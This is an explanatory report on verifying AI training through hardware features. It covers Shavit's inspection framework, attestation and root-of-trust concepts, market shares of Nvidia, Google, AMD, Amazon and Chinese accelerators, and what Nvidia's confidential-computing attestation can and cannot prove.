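# Hardware Heterogeneity and On-Chip Verification of AI Training

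## What is on-chip verification of AI training, and what does it need from a chip?

On-chip verification uses functions built into an AI chip to give an outsider evidence about how the chip's owner uses it. The outsider might be a regulator checking a company's report, or a government checking a rival's compliance with a treaty. The evidence might concern which chip did the work, what software it was running, how much computing it performed, or whether a training run matches the developer's description. Much of the published work uses Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip as its only example, but developers now also train large models on many other designs.

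### Why rules on training look to hardware

Training a large AI model means adjusting billions of numbers, called the model's weights, over weeks or months of repeated calculation. This work runs on accelerators such as the H100 and Google's TPU, which are chips built to multiply large grids of numbers quickly. Thousands of accelerators take up a building and draw a great deal of power, so they are harder to hide than data and code, which anyone can copy easily and with little trace.

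The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives technical reasons for starting verification with computing power. Advanced models need huge amounts of it, and few companies have enough. Computing power is measurable, the machines that provide it are physically detectable, and governments can withhold them. One manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips.

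Some laws already rely on training compute being measurable. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on the makers of general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the United States and Britain all rely on developers to report their own figures, and that none has an independent technical means of checking them.

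Within one country, a regulator can rely on cloud companies and auditors. Evidence from the chip is most appealing between rival states, which may have no third party they all trust. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements. Seven call for on-site inspectors, four include on-chip verification, four include cryptographic proof of training, and three include rerunning declared workloads.

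### The security terms

Every accelerator carries firmware, low-level software, usually signed by the chip's maker, that starts the chip and controls its basic operation. Nvidia, for example, used firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics chips, a precedent that Shavit (2023) cites in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*

A root of trust is the small part of a chip that holds a secret key and that the chip's other security claims depend on. Nvidia fuses such keys into each H100 during manufacturing.

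Attestation builds on that key. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), by the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, starts with a device that has a unique built-in key pair and a certificate from its vendor. Suppose a bank rents an accelerator from a cloud company. Before sending any data, the bank requests an attestation, which is a report of the chip's identity, firmware and settings, signed with the chip's secret key. The signature shows that the report came from a genuine chip. To check that the firmware is the right one, the bank also needs a reference value, a known-good record to compare with the report. A typical reference value is the hash that the maker publishes for each firmware release (a short fingerprint computed from the file, which changes if anyone alters it). If the maker publishes no reference values, the bank can confirm that the report is authentic but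 can't tell whether the firmware is the right one.

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor, designed so that the machine's operator cannot read or alter its contents. A hospital could use one to run a model on patient records in a rented data centre without showing the records to the data centre's staff. According to *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the research non-profit MIRI, the chip in effect records what software runs and restricts what it can do. The protection is imperfect, and researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in such environments on ordinary processors.

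### Shavit's framework

Shavit's 2023 paper combines these parts into a scheme for checking whole training runs. A prover owns the chips and makes claims about their use, and a verifier checks those claims. Shavit assumes that the prover may want to break the rules but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. A scheme therefore succeeds if it makes detection likely enough.

A large model does not fit into one accelerator's memory, so each chip in a cluster holds a slice of the weights. To begin verification, the firmware briefly interrupts the chip at random moments, copies the chip's slice to the prover's storage and computes a hash of the copy. The chip either stores the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. Because training changes the weights at every step, a slice identifies one run at one moment.

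The developer then has to account for the fingerprints. For each run it keeps a transcript with the settings, the training data in order and full copies of the weights at intervals. At first it hands over only hashes of these, which commit it to that record without revealing trade secrets. Later, the parties load the transcript itself onto a sealed cluster of machines that both sides trust, and they repeat selected stretches of the training. A stretch passes if the repeated calculation ends close enough to the weights the developer recorded. This step, called recomputation, spares the verifier from repeating the entire run. It is also the least settled part of the scheme. Other researchers have produced false transcripts that passed an early version of the test, and Shavit leaves a provably secure version to future work.

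The third part is inspection. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its attestation, but expects most such attacks to leave visible damage. So inspectors pick chips at random, confirm each serial number, read the stored hashes, check them against the developer's transcripts and look for tampering. They can do this at the data centre or at a neutral site.

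The number of inspections needed depends on *q*, the share of the owner's chips that took part in a forbidden run, and *r*, the chance that a participating chip logged at least one snapshot of it. The probability that *s* random inspections all miss the run is (1 − *qr*)^*s*. If the limit is roughly 10²⁵ FLOP, an owner with 100,000 H100s needs about 3,800 of them to exceed it by the same amount within 30 days, so *q* is nearly 4 per cent. With one snapshot per chip every ten days on average, *r* is 95 per cent. A 90 per cent chance of detection then takes a little over 60 inspections a month; Shavit's figure is 771 a year. For a limit at the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, some thirty times lower, Shavit's figure rises to 24,300 a year, because a smaller run needs fewer chips and each random inspection is less likely to pick one of them.

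Shavit also estimated how many inspectors a worldwide system would need. Ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would require about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a more recent count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, and the number of inspections needed for a training run of a given size grows in proportion to the number of chips.

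The framework fails if the prover has chips that the verifier does not know about, so its last part is monitoring the chip supply chain. Governments would record each chip as it leaves the factory, track it through packaging and sale, and keep a directory of owners. If chips went missing, the last recorded holder would be responsible for them. Shavit thought this was feasible because in 2023 fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make chips with small enough features.

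Accelerators also run climate models and other scientific work, and Shavit acknowledges that the firmware has no straightforward way to tell these jobs from AI training. Until someone finds one, owners would have to exempt some chips from logging, and the guarantee would cover only the remaining chips.

### Four requirements

The framework depends on four properties of the chip, and other schemes for checking training need some or all of them.

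The chip needs an identity that nobody can copy. Otherwise an owner could present one clean chip in place of many, and the random sample would no longer represent the owner's chips. Shavit asks for a permanent serial number and a root of trust whose key is hard to steal.

On-chip verification needs firmware that an outsider can measure. The verifier has to know that the logging firmware was running during training, and that the owner had not rolled it back to an older version without logging. The verifier also has to trust whoever wrote the firmware. Shavit warns that a chip maker and a prover could collude on firmware that secretly stops logging, which is a serious worry when the prover is a powerful state.

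Rules that set limits in FLOP require a count of operations that the chip's owner cannot falsify. Shavit would calculate this count from the training transcript. Other designs would meter operations inside the chip, but different manufacturers' meters might not count the same thing.

The fourth property is arithmetic that someone else can repeat. Shavit notes that small irregularities make two repetitions of a run drift apart even on identical hardware, so the verifier has to allow some tolerance. If honest reruns differ a lot from the original, the tolerance has to be wide, which makes it easier for a false transcript to pass.

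### How far the technology has got

Ansari's April 2026 survey is the broadest attempt to grade the engineering feasibility of these ideas. It covers 20 mechanisms (seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement) and places them on a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have working prototypes or products. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering effort but no basic research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are concepts with no clear way to build them. Some mechanisms fall on two steps, depending on the version.

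Four entries on Ansari's list correspond roughly to the four requirements:

| Requirement | Nearest mechanism in Ansari's list | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Registry of chips from factory to disposal | Near-term |
| Measurable firmware | Remote attestation | Near-term on existing commercial security features; requires R&D to withstand a hostile state |
| Trusted count | Metering of operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
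| Repeatable arithmetic | Proof of training, with partial reruns | Requires R&D |

Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are generally the least mature. On-chip metering, proof of training and hardware off-switches all still need research. Physical inspection is an exception, since a treaty would rely on it heavily and inspectors could start now. Ansari adopts an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that the on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to reach enough of the world's chips.

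The ratings are Ansari's own reading of public literature, without input from a panel of experts, and Ansari acknowledges that secret or proprietary work may be further along. Specialists' estimates for hardware verification between states, gathered by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

No one has yet published a case of on-chip verification applied to a real large training run. Ansari found that nobody had fabricated the leading designs for on-chip metering, and that no proof-of-training system could handle the largest runs at an acceptable cost. Little had changed by 1 December 2026, when David (in Somerville) wrote in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools "aren't ready to deploy today". David disclaims expertise, but the published research also suggests that the tools aren't ready.

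That record consists of prototypes and small trials. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) presented a proof of concept that used hardware security features to tie a model to the process that produced it. *PAL\*M* (2026) is a research framework that extends attestation to generative models and their training on combined CPU and GPU systems.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reports the closest thing to a test on a real training run. Its system fingerprints the weights at every update and replays occasional steps as a check. It was tested on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters (weights). On the largest, training took up to 1.19 times as long and used up to 1.11 times the memory. This overhead is modest, but the models were far smaller than GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters in 2020. The evidence also comes from software running beside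 the training program, with no root of trust in the accelerator. The practical version of the system assumes that the trainer cannot forge or alter one disguised component. That assumption is reasonable for an academic leaderboard but would be a weak basis for a treaty.

Purely mathematical proofs would remove the need to trust either the chip or such a component, but they are slow. Liu and Sharma cite a method that needs just under a second per update for a model of 10 million parameters, and judge such methods usually too slow to be practical. Progress has been faster for inference, the running of a finished model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes cryptographic proofs that a given response came from a given model, though these do not cover how the developer trained it. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*,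 sees growing interest in checking inference first, which could support a pause on training. Lui writes that checking training is arguably harder but would let some training continue under agreed limits.

Shavit's sampling formula uses a single figure for a chip's daily output, and the worked examples use the H100's. The paper makes some allowance for other hardware by suggesting that an accelerator that cannot attest to its firmware might have to be permanently joined to a host processor that can. It also warns that keeping trusted clusters compatible with the provers' own machines may be hard. Both remarks concern hardware heterogeneity, the use of many accelerator designs that differ in arithmetic, security features, firmware and ownership. What happens to verification when identity, firmware, counting and arithmetic differ from one chip to the next?

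## How many chip designs train AI models, and who controls them?

At the end of 2025 Nvidia's chips provided about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, so a verification scheme that worked only on Nvidia hardware would have missed the other third. That figure comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates chip sales from company accounts, analysts' reports and evidence about data centres. According to its *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million accelerators by late 2025, and about half of those were Nvidia's.

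The other four are Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Together with Cambricon, a smaller Chinese firm, the five offered nearly 30 chip models between 2022 and 2025, according to the product lists that Epoch AI uses for its estimates. The chips fall into three groups: merchant chips, which a designer sells to many buyers; in-house chips, which a company designs mainly for its own data centres; and Chinese chips, which serve a largely separate market.

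### Merchant chips

Nvidia designs its chips and TSMC fabricates them. Firms such as Dell and Supermicro assemble many of the servers, and cloud companies buy the servers and rent out computing time. In 2025, for example, OpenAI trained its models and ran them for customers mostly on Nvidia chips, which it rented from companies such as Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave.

AMD's Instinct line is Nvidia's largest competitor among chips that anyone can buy, but AMD sold only about 800,000 of them between January 2024 and September 2025. Some went to scientific computing, including about 44,500 in the American supercomputer El Capitan, whose workloads Shavit's firmware could not easily distinguish from AI training. Epoch's sales estimates count all chips delivered, regardless of use, so they don't show what share of AMD's chips is used to train large models.

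### In-house chips

Google's TPU is by far the largest line of in-house chips. Google designs the architecture, and Broadcom, an American chip company, handles the physical design and places orders with TSMC. Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, trains and runs its models on TPUs, which outside customers also rent through Google's cloud.

Epoch AI classes the v5p and v7 TPUs as focused on training, and the v4, v5e and v6e as better suited to inference, which means running finished models. The training-focused versions made up only about a sixth of all TPU computing power by early November 2025, based on the sum of quarterly figures Epoch published in January 2026. A verifier could not safely ignore the rest, because Epoch describes only one old version, the v4i, as inference-only.

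Amazon's subsidiary Annapurna Labs develops the Trainium chip with support from the design firms Marvell and Alchip. Amazon had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026. Anthropic is by far the largest outside customer.

Other in-house chips are newer or weaker. By March 2026 Meta had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its MTIA chips, but Epoch thinks most were early versions with a small fraction of an H100's power. The Verge Today (2026) reported that Meta designed the newer MTIA 300 to train the systems that rank and recommend posts on Instagram and Facebook. Training those systems is different from training a large language model. Microsoft has deployed some of its Maia chips and published little about them. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reported that Broadcom started shipping OpenAI's first chip in 2026. There are too few public figures on Maia and the OpenAI chip to tell how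 much training either does.

Google has also begun selling complete TPU systems to other companies, which makes the distinction between in-house and merchant chips less clear. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated Anthropic's demand at a million TPUs or more. When Google sells a TPU, one company has written the chip's firmware and another runs the data centre. That may help a verifier who worries about collusion between the two, but it also adds a firm whose cooperation the verifier needs.

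### Chinese chips

Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C are the leading Chinese-designed accelerators. Epoch's best estimate is 450,000 chips in 2024 and 800,000 in 2025. Other estimates for 2025 go as low as 200,000, from the US Commerce Department. Almost all the buyers are Chinese. During 2025, Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least on paper, after tighter US rules interrupted Nvidia's official exports.

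Cambricon began as an offshoot of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It sold about 25,000 of its Siyuan 590 chips in 2024 and 110,000 in 2025, and reportedly aims for 500,000 accelerators in 2026. Observers widely believe that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, was its main customer in 2024 and took about four-fifths of the supply. As with AMD, sales estimates don't show how many of the chips are used for training.

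The evidence that a design trains the largest models is therefore strong for Nvidia's chips and Google's TPUs, indirect but fairly good for Trainium, and weak for everything else in the public sales data.

### Why a share of chips is not a share of computing

A new accelerator can do many times the work of an old one, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts every chip into H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations (calculations on short, low-precision numbers) by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Trainium2 is rated at 1,299 trillion operations a second and the H100 at 1,979 trillion, so a Trainium2 counts as 0.66 of an H100. A TPU v7 counts as about 2.3.

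The table below combines several of Epoch AI's estimates for late 2025. The figure for Nvidia's computing power comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the figure for Google's from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and most of the others from the sales data. The shares are rough fractions of a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents.

| Designer | Chips (millions) | H100-equivalents (millions) | Share of computing power |
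|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | about 10 | over 13 | about 66% |
| Google | 5.7 | almost 4 | just under 20% |
| AMD | 0.8 | 1.0 | about 5% |
| Amazon (Trainium2 only) | 1.4 | 0.9 | about 5% |
| Huawei | 1.25 | 0.7 | 3–4% |
| Cambricon | 0.14 | 0.04 | under 1% |

AMD's figures end in September 2025 and Google's chip count ends in early November. Google had more than half as many chips as Nvidia but less than a third of the computing power, because many TPUs are small. Computing power per chip can also vary within one product line. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of 2 million H100s. A year earlier, roughly the same number of TPUs had the power of only 0.8 million H100s.

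These numbers are less certain than they look. Most of Epoch AI's ranges extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction from the central estimate. In March 2026, Epoch cut its count of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed a total. The ratings also describe theoretical peak speed, and Epoch warns that Huawei's may not match real performance.

The difference affects how many chips inspectors must check. In Shavit's example, 3,800 H100s could exceed the limit within 30 days. On paper, about 1,500 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips could do the same work. In a fleet of 100,000 chips, the share used in the forbidden run would fall from nearly 4 per cent to 1.5 per cent. Inspectors picking chips at random would then need about two and a half times as many inspections to have the same chance of catching it.

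The 20.2 million "chips" that Koopmanschap and Barten take from Epoch are probably H100-equivalents, not physical chips. They assign 1.12 million of the 20.2 million to China, which is close to the share of world computing power that Epoch gives to Chinese owners, but too low for a count of physical chips, since Epoch counts 1.25 million Huawei chips alone for 2024 and 2025. The number of physical chips also happened to be about 20 million, so the inspection workload that follows from Shavit's formula hardly changes.

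### Nvidia's falling share

Nvidia's lead has shrunk, though by less than it first appears from Epoch's data. Nvidia accounted for 87 per cent of the computing power sold from 2022 to the end of 2023, based on the sum of Epoch's quarterly estimates as of January 2026. Its cumulative share fell to 68 per cent by the end of 2024 and 63 per cent by October 2025.

The estimates overstate the drop in Nvidia's share for two reasons. Epoch counted AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from 2024, although it puts their combined share at under 10 per cent early that year. The estimates also predate the cut to Amazon's total, which raises Nvidia's share for late 2025 back to about 66 per cent. Even so, Nvidia's share fell from around 80 per cent or more to two-thirds in two years. Google gained part of the share Nvidia lost, and AMD, Amazon and Huawei gained the rest.

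The mix of chip designs can keep changing quickly because total computing power is growing so fast. Chips sold in 2025 provided about half of the world's computing power by the end of that year.

### Designers, owners and users

The company that designs a chip often neither owns nor uses it. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google held about a quarter of the total. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent, excluding smuggled chips and any computing they rented abroad. Epoch separately estimates, from customs records and China's own production, that about 10 per cent of the computing power sold since 2022 is in China and 72 per cent is in the United States.

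Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch could attribute 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to an owning company. Of the rest, 1.12 million belong to the category "China" and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown. Epoch makes these attributions by dividing estimated sales among buyers, using company disclosures and analysts' reports. Nobody follows individual serial numbers, and Epoch's published map of data centres accounts for only 15 per cent of the total. The parties to a treaty that relied on a register of chips would have to build that register almost from nothing.

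Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI used for research, training and running models at the end of 2025. The estimated total for these five leading developers was about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 30 per cent of the world's supply. The remaining chips did other work, such as recommending posts or serving cloud customers, and a regulator sampling chips at random would mostly select from these.

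Anthropic is an example of a developer that depends on several chip designs. It owns very little of its hardware. In 2025 it rented mainly from Amazon and Google, and used a mix of Nvidia chips, Trainium and TPUs. To estimate the mix, Epoch started from a memo to investors in which OpenAI put Anthropic's data-centre capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of the year. A rival's memo is weak evidence, and Epoch widened its range to allow for bias.

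Epoch then looked at Project Rainier, a group of data centres that Amazon built to supply Anthropic. The campus in Indiana held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, equivalent to 470,000 H100s. From this, Epoch estimated that Trainium2 made up 35 to 70 per cent of Anthropic's capacity, measured by electrical power, with a middle estimate of just over half. Anthropic had about 1.19 million H100-equivalents in total across all three designs.

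That total covers training and everything else, but Epoch also reports that most of Anthropic's computing costs in 2025 went to research and training. If Trainium2 was more than half of the fleet, and research and training took more than half of the computing, then Trainium2 must have done some of the research and training. This inference is loose because it compares year-end capacity with spending over the whole year. A mixed fleet also doesn't mean that any single training run used several designs, since a developer can keep each run on one kind of chip.

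Mixed fleets are also hard to measure from outside, because spending and electrical capacity can give very different estimates of their size. Anthropic's reported spending on cloud computing in 2025 was 42 per cent of OpenAI's, but its electrical capacity at the end of the year was about 75 per cent. Epoch suggests several possible reasons, including growth late in the year, a difference in accounting and the lower price of TPUs and Trainium.

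Anthropic and OpenAI are both adding chip designs. Anthropic has secured roughly 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027, according to City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal*. OpenAI has its own chip and a large contract with Cerebras, a start-up that makes chips for fast responses.

### Several generations at once

A verification scheme that covered only Nvidia chips would still have to handle several designs. In the first three months of 2025, Nvidia sold about 330,000 H100s and H200s, 520,000 B200s from its newer Blackwell generation, and 360,000 H20s, a version it had weakened to meet American export rules for China. On paper, one B200 can do as much computation as 17 H20s. Google switches production from one TPU to the next more abruptly than Nvidia does, but it makes its cheaper chips and its training chips at the same time.

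AI chips stay useful for years. Epoch measured the time between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, for leading chips from Nvidia's V100 onward. The median was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. Many accelerators sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still running, even if no one trains a leading model on them now. New security features would therefore reach only some of the world's chips at first, and a verifier would have to set rules for older chips or get owners to retire them.

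### One supply chain, and a second in China

Chip manufacturing remains more concentrated than chip design. TSMC makes nearly all leading accelerators, whether Nvidia, AMD, Google or Amazon designed them. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest features. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* tracks how the four American designers use the same advanced wafers, memory and TSMC packaging process, which joins memory to processor.

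Few plants are involved in making AI chips, and TSMC's packaging has no rival of comparable scale or yield. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that this concentration makes it feasible to track every new AI chip from the factory onward, as Shavit proposed. The small number of plants also means that governments could halt production if tracking failed.

That argument works well for counting and registering chips, since a factory can record each one it makes, whoever designed it. The factory has much less influence over what the chip can later be used to prove. The designer fixes the circuits before production starts and sends the factory finished files describing the chip's layout, as IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* explains. The designer also usually supplies and signs the firmware. With TSMC's help, a verifier could register most of the world's new accelerators, but it would still need each designer's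 help to check what the chips were running.

China is partly outside this chain. Huawei now uses separate manufacturers for its Ascend chips because export controls restricted its access to TSMC. This separation is recent and may be incomplete. Until the United States tightened the rules, Huawei used processor dies from TSMC and imported its high-bandwidth memory. Epoch suggests that the Commerce Department's low figure of 200,000 Ascends for 2025 may include only chips made entirely in China. If so, and if Epoch's own total of 800,000 is right, three-quarters of that year's Ascends contained important foreign parts.

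Cambricon's chips are made by SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, on a process roughly equal to TSMC's 7-nanometre generation. The American designers use TSMC's 3- to 5-nanometre lines. Under the arrangement Koopmanschap and Barten describe, any factory that inspectors could not track would have to stop production. Stopping production at SMIC would require China's consent. The more of its own parts China makes, the less information a register at TSMC would contain about Chinese chips.

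## What can each maker's chip prove about itself today?

An Nvidia data-centre GPU can give an outsider good evidence of which chip it is and whether it is running firmware that Nvidia approved. Nvidia has extended this evidence from single chips to eight-chip servers and, in its newest generation, to 72-chip racks. The chip's report contains no information about the training run, such as the data, the amount of computing or the resulting model.

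Nvidia developed these functions for confidential computing, which means processing data inside a trusted execution environment. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes Nvidia's system as the first commercial one for GPUs. Nvidia introduced it with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The company has published few details of how the system works inside, so the researchers, from IBM and Ohio State University, reconstructed much of the design from patents and by adding monitoring code to Nvidia's open-source drivers.

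### One attestation from start to finish

Suppose an AI lab rents an H100 from a cloud company and wants to check the chip before loading a secret model.

The check depends on the chip's root of trust, a unique, unchangeable key that Nvidia fuses in at the factory. According to Gu and colleagues, only one small security processor inside the GPU can read the key. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* states that the key is never exposed to software, firmware or the host machine.

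When the H100 starts, a small processor inside it starts first. The driver, the software that lets the server control the GPU, sends this processor the firmware that will manage the rest of the chip. In a step called secure boot, the processor checks that Nvidia signed the firmware before letting it run.

Secure boot protects the chip but doesn't give the lab any evidence. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) explains that the chip needs only the maker's public key for secure boot, and that key isn't secret. For attestation, the chip needs its own secret key to sign reports, and anyone who extracted that key could forge them.

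The chip also has to record what it started. In a measured start-up, each stage computes a hash of the next stage before handing over control, and stores the result where later software cannot rewrite it. By the end, the chip holds hashes of its firmware and settings.

The lab's software now asks for a report and sends a nonce, a random number used only once. The chip puts the nonce in the report, so that a dishonest operator cannot pass off an old report as a new one, and signs the report with an attestation key derived from the secrets built into the chip. Gu and colleagues could not establish which of the GPU's security processors signs, because Nvidia's patents and one of its conference talks name different ones. Both processors are inside the trusted part of the chip, so security does not depend on which one signs.

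The lab checks the signature next. A chain of certificates connects the chip's attestation key to Nvidia, and the lab confirms that each certificate is genuine and unexpired. It also checks with an Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked any of them, for example because a key was stolen.

The last step is to compare the chip's measurements with reference values. Nvidia publishes one signed file of known-good measurements for the driver and another for the GPU's start-up firmware. If the chip's measurements match both files, the lab knows that the chip is a genuine H100 running software that Nvidia released. The lab can then send the key that decrypts its model.

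The GPU cannot provide all of this protection alone. In a rented virtual machine (a software-defined computer that runs on part of a physical server), the server's main processor must have its own trusted execution environment, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The main processor signs a separate report, and Intel's documentation describes two independent verifiers, one run by Intel and one by Nvidia. Gu and colleagues point out that a break-in on the processor's side would also undermine the GPU's protection. Researchers have found several security flaws in both TDX and SEV-SNP.

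Nvidia says attestation typically happens once, at start-up, which suits a customer checking whether it is safe to send a secret. But a training run lasts for weeks, and an attestation report describes the chip only at the moment the chip signs it, so a verifier would need fresh reports throughout the run.

### How much depends on Nvidia

Nvidia creates each chip's identity, signs its firmware, publishes the reference values and runs the service that reports revoked certificates. It will also compare a chip's measurements with the reference values for the customer. The Nvidia Attestation Suite provides online services for remote verification, reference values and certificate status.

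A verifier can avoid the first service by running Nvidia's verification software on its own machine, but it still needs Nvidia's reference values and certificate records. A page from the IETF, the body that sets many internet standards, describes a public Nvidia service for looking up the reference values. The page's examples include values for network cards and switches as well as GPUs.

According to its privacy notice, Nvidia also collects the internet address of anyone who uses the service and the unique identity of the GPU. This matters little to a bank or a hospital, but an inspector from a foreign government would reveal to an American company which chips they were checking and when.

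Even a perfect match with the reference values leaves the verifier with a question about the firmware. The match shows that the chip runs exactly the version Nvidia released, but most of that firmware is secret, so an outsider cannot read it to find out everything it does. Even what the measurements cover can be hard to work out. One developer, trying to understand the process on Hopper chips, went to Nvidia's forum to ask *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*

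Shavit's plan needs firmware that regularly fingerprints the model's weights. Because the H100 accepts only firmware signed by Nvidia, neither a regulator nor a developer could add this function without Nvidia's help. The verifier would then have to trust Nvidia's description of the firmware or persuade Nvidia to let it read the code.

Nvidia's system also has limits that matter more for a regulator than for an ordinary customer. It is designed to withstand an attacker who may control the server's operating system, intercept traffic between the main processor and the GPU, install different GPU firmware or remove the GPU. Gu and colleagues list two threats that it does not cover. One is an attacker who opens the chip's package to probe the circuits, which is difficult and likely to destroy the chip. The other is an operator who shuts the service down.

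Attestation cannot force a chip to produce a report. A customer whose service stops will notice and complain, but a chip owner who wants to hide a training run may prefer to send no report. Any rule that relied on these reports would need a provision for chips that don't send one.

Even customers who want to use attestation find it difficult. VentureBeat cites a survey by the market researcher IDC and the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, in which 84 per cent of respondents reported difficulty validating attestations.

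### From one chip to a rack

Large training runs use thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, so a verifier needs to know about the links between chips as well as the chips themselves. Nvidia's GPUs exchange data within a server over NVLink, the company's own high-speed connection. The first version of Nvidia's protection did not cover NVLink.

Gu and colleagues ran into this limit on their test machine, which held eight H100s but did not support protection across several GPUs, so they tested one at a time. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) likewise found that data crossing NVLink between H100s had no protection, and customers who wanted security had to send it through the server's main processor. The H100 also did not encrypt its high-bandwidth memory.

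Nvidia's first answer was Protected PCIe, a mode for servers with eight H100s or H200s. Nvidia describes it as placing the eight GPUs and four switch chips in one protected virtual machine and attesting the configuration of both, so a verifier can check every GPU and switch chip in the server. Nvidia left out NVLink encryption to keep the links fast, so data moving between the chips is secure only if nobody interferes with the links.

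The Blackwell generation added circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic at nearly full speed, but the chips reached customers before the function worked. On an Nvidia forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user found that NVLink disappeared when eight GPUs ran in protected mode, and was told that support would come in a later release. The user eventually confirmed that eight B200s were working with the 590 series drivers, whereas the earlier 580 series had supported single B200s. Nvidia now lists protection for up to eight B200s or B300s with encrypted links.

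In October 2026 Nvidia extended its support for confidential computing to larger systems. According to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), these include the Grace Blackwell NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, and servers with eight of the newer Rubin chips. Google's cloud is extending its own support to machines that use the Blackwell rack. Sina does not specify whether a single protected environment can cover all 72 GPUs.

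Nvidia is more explicit about its Vera Rubin rack. Its product page advertises one security domain that spans 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 main processors and the connections between them.

A 2025 paper's claim that Nvidia cannot protect several GPUs together is therefore out of date. But a rack is much smaller than a training cluster. The 3,800 H100s in Shavit's example would fill 475 eight-GPU servers, and each server would produce its own evidence. To check the whole run, a verifier would also need evidence that these servers, and no others, had worked together.

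The equipment that connects servers can provide part of that evidence. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers attestation for several of its network cards and for the switch chip in its newest NVLink system. Combining the reports is harder. The programme of the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) included an Nvidia talk on a "multi-node solution" and the challenge of attesting dozens of GPUs, main processors and switches as one system.

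Protection also slows training. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work at the company Confidential.ai, compared the same server with protection on and off. They used eight B200s and trained two models of about 41 and 43 billion parameters. Protection slowed training by about 10 to 13 per cent, which would add roughly four days to a month-long run. It slowed the running of finished models by only about 1 to 3 per cent on a well-configured system.

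Training slows down more because the GPUs must repeatedly combine their results, and all of that traffic is encrypted. The arithmetic inside each GPU runs as fast as before. Asad and Grunseid expect traffic between servers to be harder to protect for structural reasons, but they did not measure it, so the slowdown for a cluster of thousands of chips is unknown.

Nvidia's own figures are for running finished models. The company advertises up to 98 per cent of normal performance, but in its published test of a B300 server, only two of 14 combinations of workload and prompt length reached that level. The worst lost 7.5 per cent.

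Some of Nvidia's chips for China also have the basic functions. Nvidia's release notes list the firmware versions that enable single-GPU protection on the H20 and the H800, so a verifier could in principle request the same kind of report from these chips as from an H100.

### What an attestation report leaves out

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists everything the verification software can report about a chip. The current version has 31 entries for each GPU. They include the chip's model and unique identity, the versions of its driver and start-up firmware, the state of its certificates, and whether its measurements match the reference values. Two entries show whether secure boot is on and whether anyone has enabled debugging functions, which could expose protected data. An optional entry identifies the GPU's connections to switch chips.

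No entry in the attestation report describes the work the chip is doing. If two H100s had the same driver and firmware, and one was training a language model while the other simulated the climate, their reports would differ only in the chips' identities and the nonces. The first chip's report would also be the same whether it had trained for an hour or a month.

The report from the server's main processor adds a measurement of the software that the protected virtual machine loaded at launch. If that software included a known training program, the verifier could confirm that the machine had started with it. However, training data and many of the settings usually arrive after launch, so the measurement would not reveal them.

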